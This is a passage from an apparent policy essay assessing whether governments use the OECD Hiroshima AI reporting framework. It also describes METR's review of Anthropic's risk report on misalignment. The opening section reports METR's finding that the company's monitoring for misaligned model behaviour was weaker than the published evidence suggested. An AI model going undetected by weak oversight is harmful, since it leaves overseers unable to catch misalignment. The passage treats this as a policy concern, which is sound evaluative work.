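METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out such a review in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and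 was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

METR had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official in Phnom Penh who read only the published report, however carefully, could therefore have come away with too high an opinion of the monitoring.

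An OECD report would not have helped prevent this mistake, because a company can truthfully tick the monitoring boxes in version 2.0 whether its monitoring is excellent or poor.

The case also suggests a better arrangement. Anthropic let an outside reviewer, METR, see withheld material, and METR published an unflattering verdict. The official still can't see the withheld examples, but can learn that they exist and that they made an informed reader more worried. That is more useful than the redacted report or a self-assessment, so an official short of time should probably read METR's review before the document it reviews.

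But this was a single review of one section of one company's report, and it came about three months after the date of the risk estimate. METR's partial reassurance will also soon be out of date. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, someone has to repeat the assessment as the models improve.

### Whether any government uses the reports

The framework's supporters expect policymakers to read the reports. One way to test this is to look for cases where something a government read in them changed what it did, such as how it worded a rule or which supplier it chose. A government that only urges companies to report is promoting the framework, not using the reports.

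Japan is the clearest case of a government using the reports. For its June 2026 guide, the communications ministry (総務省) went through the first-round answers question by question, identified tendencies and common elements, and presented examples of good practice. But according to the ministry's summary, the guide is meant to help organisations that are about to take part, so Japan used the old reports mainly to produce new ones. The guide also came out just after version 2.0 had replaced the version 1 questions it explains.

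After its G7 presidency in 2025, Canada's government issued a toolkit for small and medium-sized companies that adopt AI. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the toolkit identifies three of the code's 11 actions as especially hard for such companies: assessing risks before deployment, watching for incidents afterwards, and working with technical standards. The toolkit lists the reporting framework among its resources for technical expertise, but this is not evidence that Canadian officials learned anything from the reports.

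The Friends Group's Action Plan 2026 is the most likely place to find governments without a frontier developer using the reports. Members carry out its projects voluntarily over the following year, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The part on AI governance consists of the workshops on the reporting framework, seminars and websites for sharing knowledge, and a group study of how the Hiroshima process fits with other governance frameworks.

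The annex to the plan describes 20 projects, and only three come from national government bodies: Singapore's media development authority, Thailand's foreign ministry and Japan's development agency. The rest come from companies, associations and international organisations. Only two entries mention the reporting framework by name. Anthropic notes that it reports through the framework, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea plans to compare the framework with the governance systems of schools. None of the 20 projects commits a government to analysing the reports, using them in a purchasing decision or questioning a company about its answers.

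Some of the projects could still help the Cambodian official. SaferAI planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, and Singapore proposed a session on the risks of AI agents, based on real deployments. Either would probably help more with the briefing than a workshop on filling in the form. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications describes the March meeting as a chance for governments and AI companies to share experiences, challenges and possible solutions. Such contact is useful because an official can ask a company's representative follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a published form. But this benefit comes from the Friends Group, and governments could have it without the reports.

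Other official references to the framework concern participation in it or its potential. In February 2026, ministers of the Global Partnership on AI named wider participation and better usability among their priorities, according to the OECD. At the New Delhi event that month, speakers discussed how common reporting could support national policy, according to the OECD's event page. In an October 2026 statement, the G7 chair pointed governments to the framework as an existing tool but did not draw on any company's answers.

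Procurement would be the most practical use of the reports, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues propose counting good reports in a supplier's favour, but there is no public sign that any government has done so. Although they had surveyed policymakers, they still treated government use as an open question in January 2026. They wrote that developers would benefit from knowing "whether and how policymakers may use their responses", and their summary lists policymakers as readers who would "eventually" benefit.

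Officials may be using the reports even though there is no public evidence of it. They rarely cite everything they read, and a procurement officer who checked a supplier's report would have no reason to announce it. The framework is also less than two years old. Still, governments have been quick to publicise how many countries have joined the Friends Group and how many companies have pledged to report. If a report had shaped a regulation, Japan or the OECD would have had good reason to mention it. The OECD could find out by asking the Friends Group's members for examples.

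### Learning how to write rules at home

A defender of the framework could reply that the six questions are the wrong test. To write sensible rules for the hospitals and banks that use AI, a government needs to know what good governance looks like, but it may not need to know how capable the next model is. The reports contain dozens of descriptions of governance by organisations that have had to put it into practice.

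This reply is right about deployers, because system cards contain little about how a transport operator or a legal research firm should manage an AI system it bought from someone else. The questionnaire is useful here even to an official who reads none of the reports. For example, a regulator could turn question 2.A of version 2.0, on the decision to deploy a system, into a rule with few changes. Candid answers would then show whether organisations of different sizes can meet the rule and what they find difficult.

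The reply is weaker for frontier developers, because better guides to good practice exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers. The twelve include Naver of South Korea, which has not reported to the OECD, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, a country whose companies can't report under the current eligibility rule. The comparison is dated, because it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the company has moved to version 3. But it puts the policies side by side, which the OECD leaves to the reader. The EU code is another model, and its measures are written as obligations that a legislator can copy.

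A government can also know what a good rule looks like without knowing when it needs one. A ministry could adopt an excellent requirement for testing AI systems before deployment and still be unprepared for a model that makes hacking much easier, because nobody there had read the system card or risk report containing the warning. If the Cambodian official has time to follow only a few sources, the OECD reports are useful for drafting rules on companies that use AI. For warnings about the models themselves, the official should follow the developers' system cards and risk reports, and the outsiders who check them.
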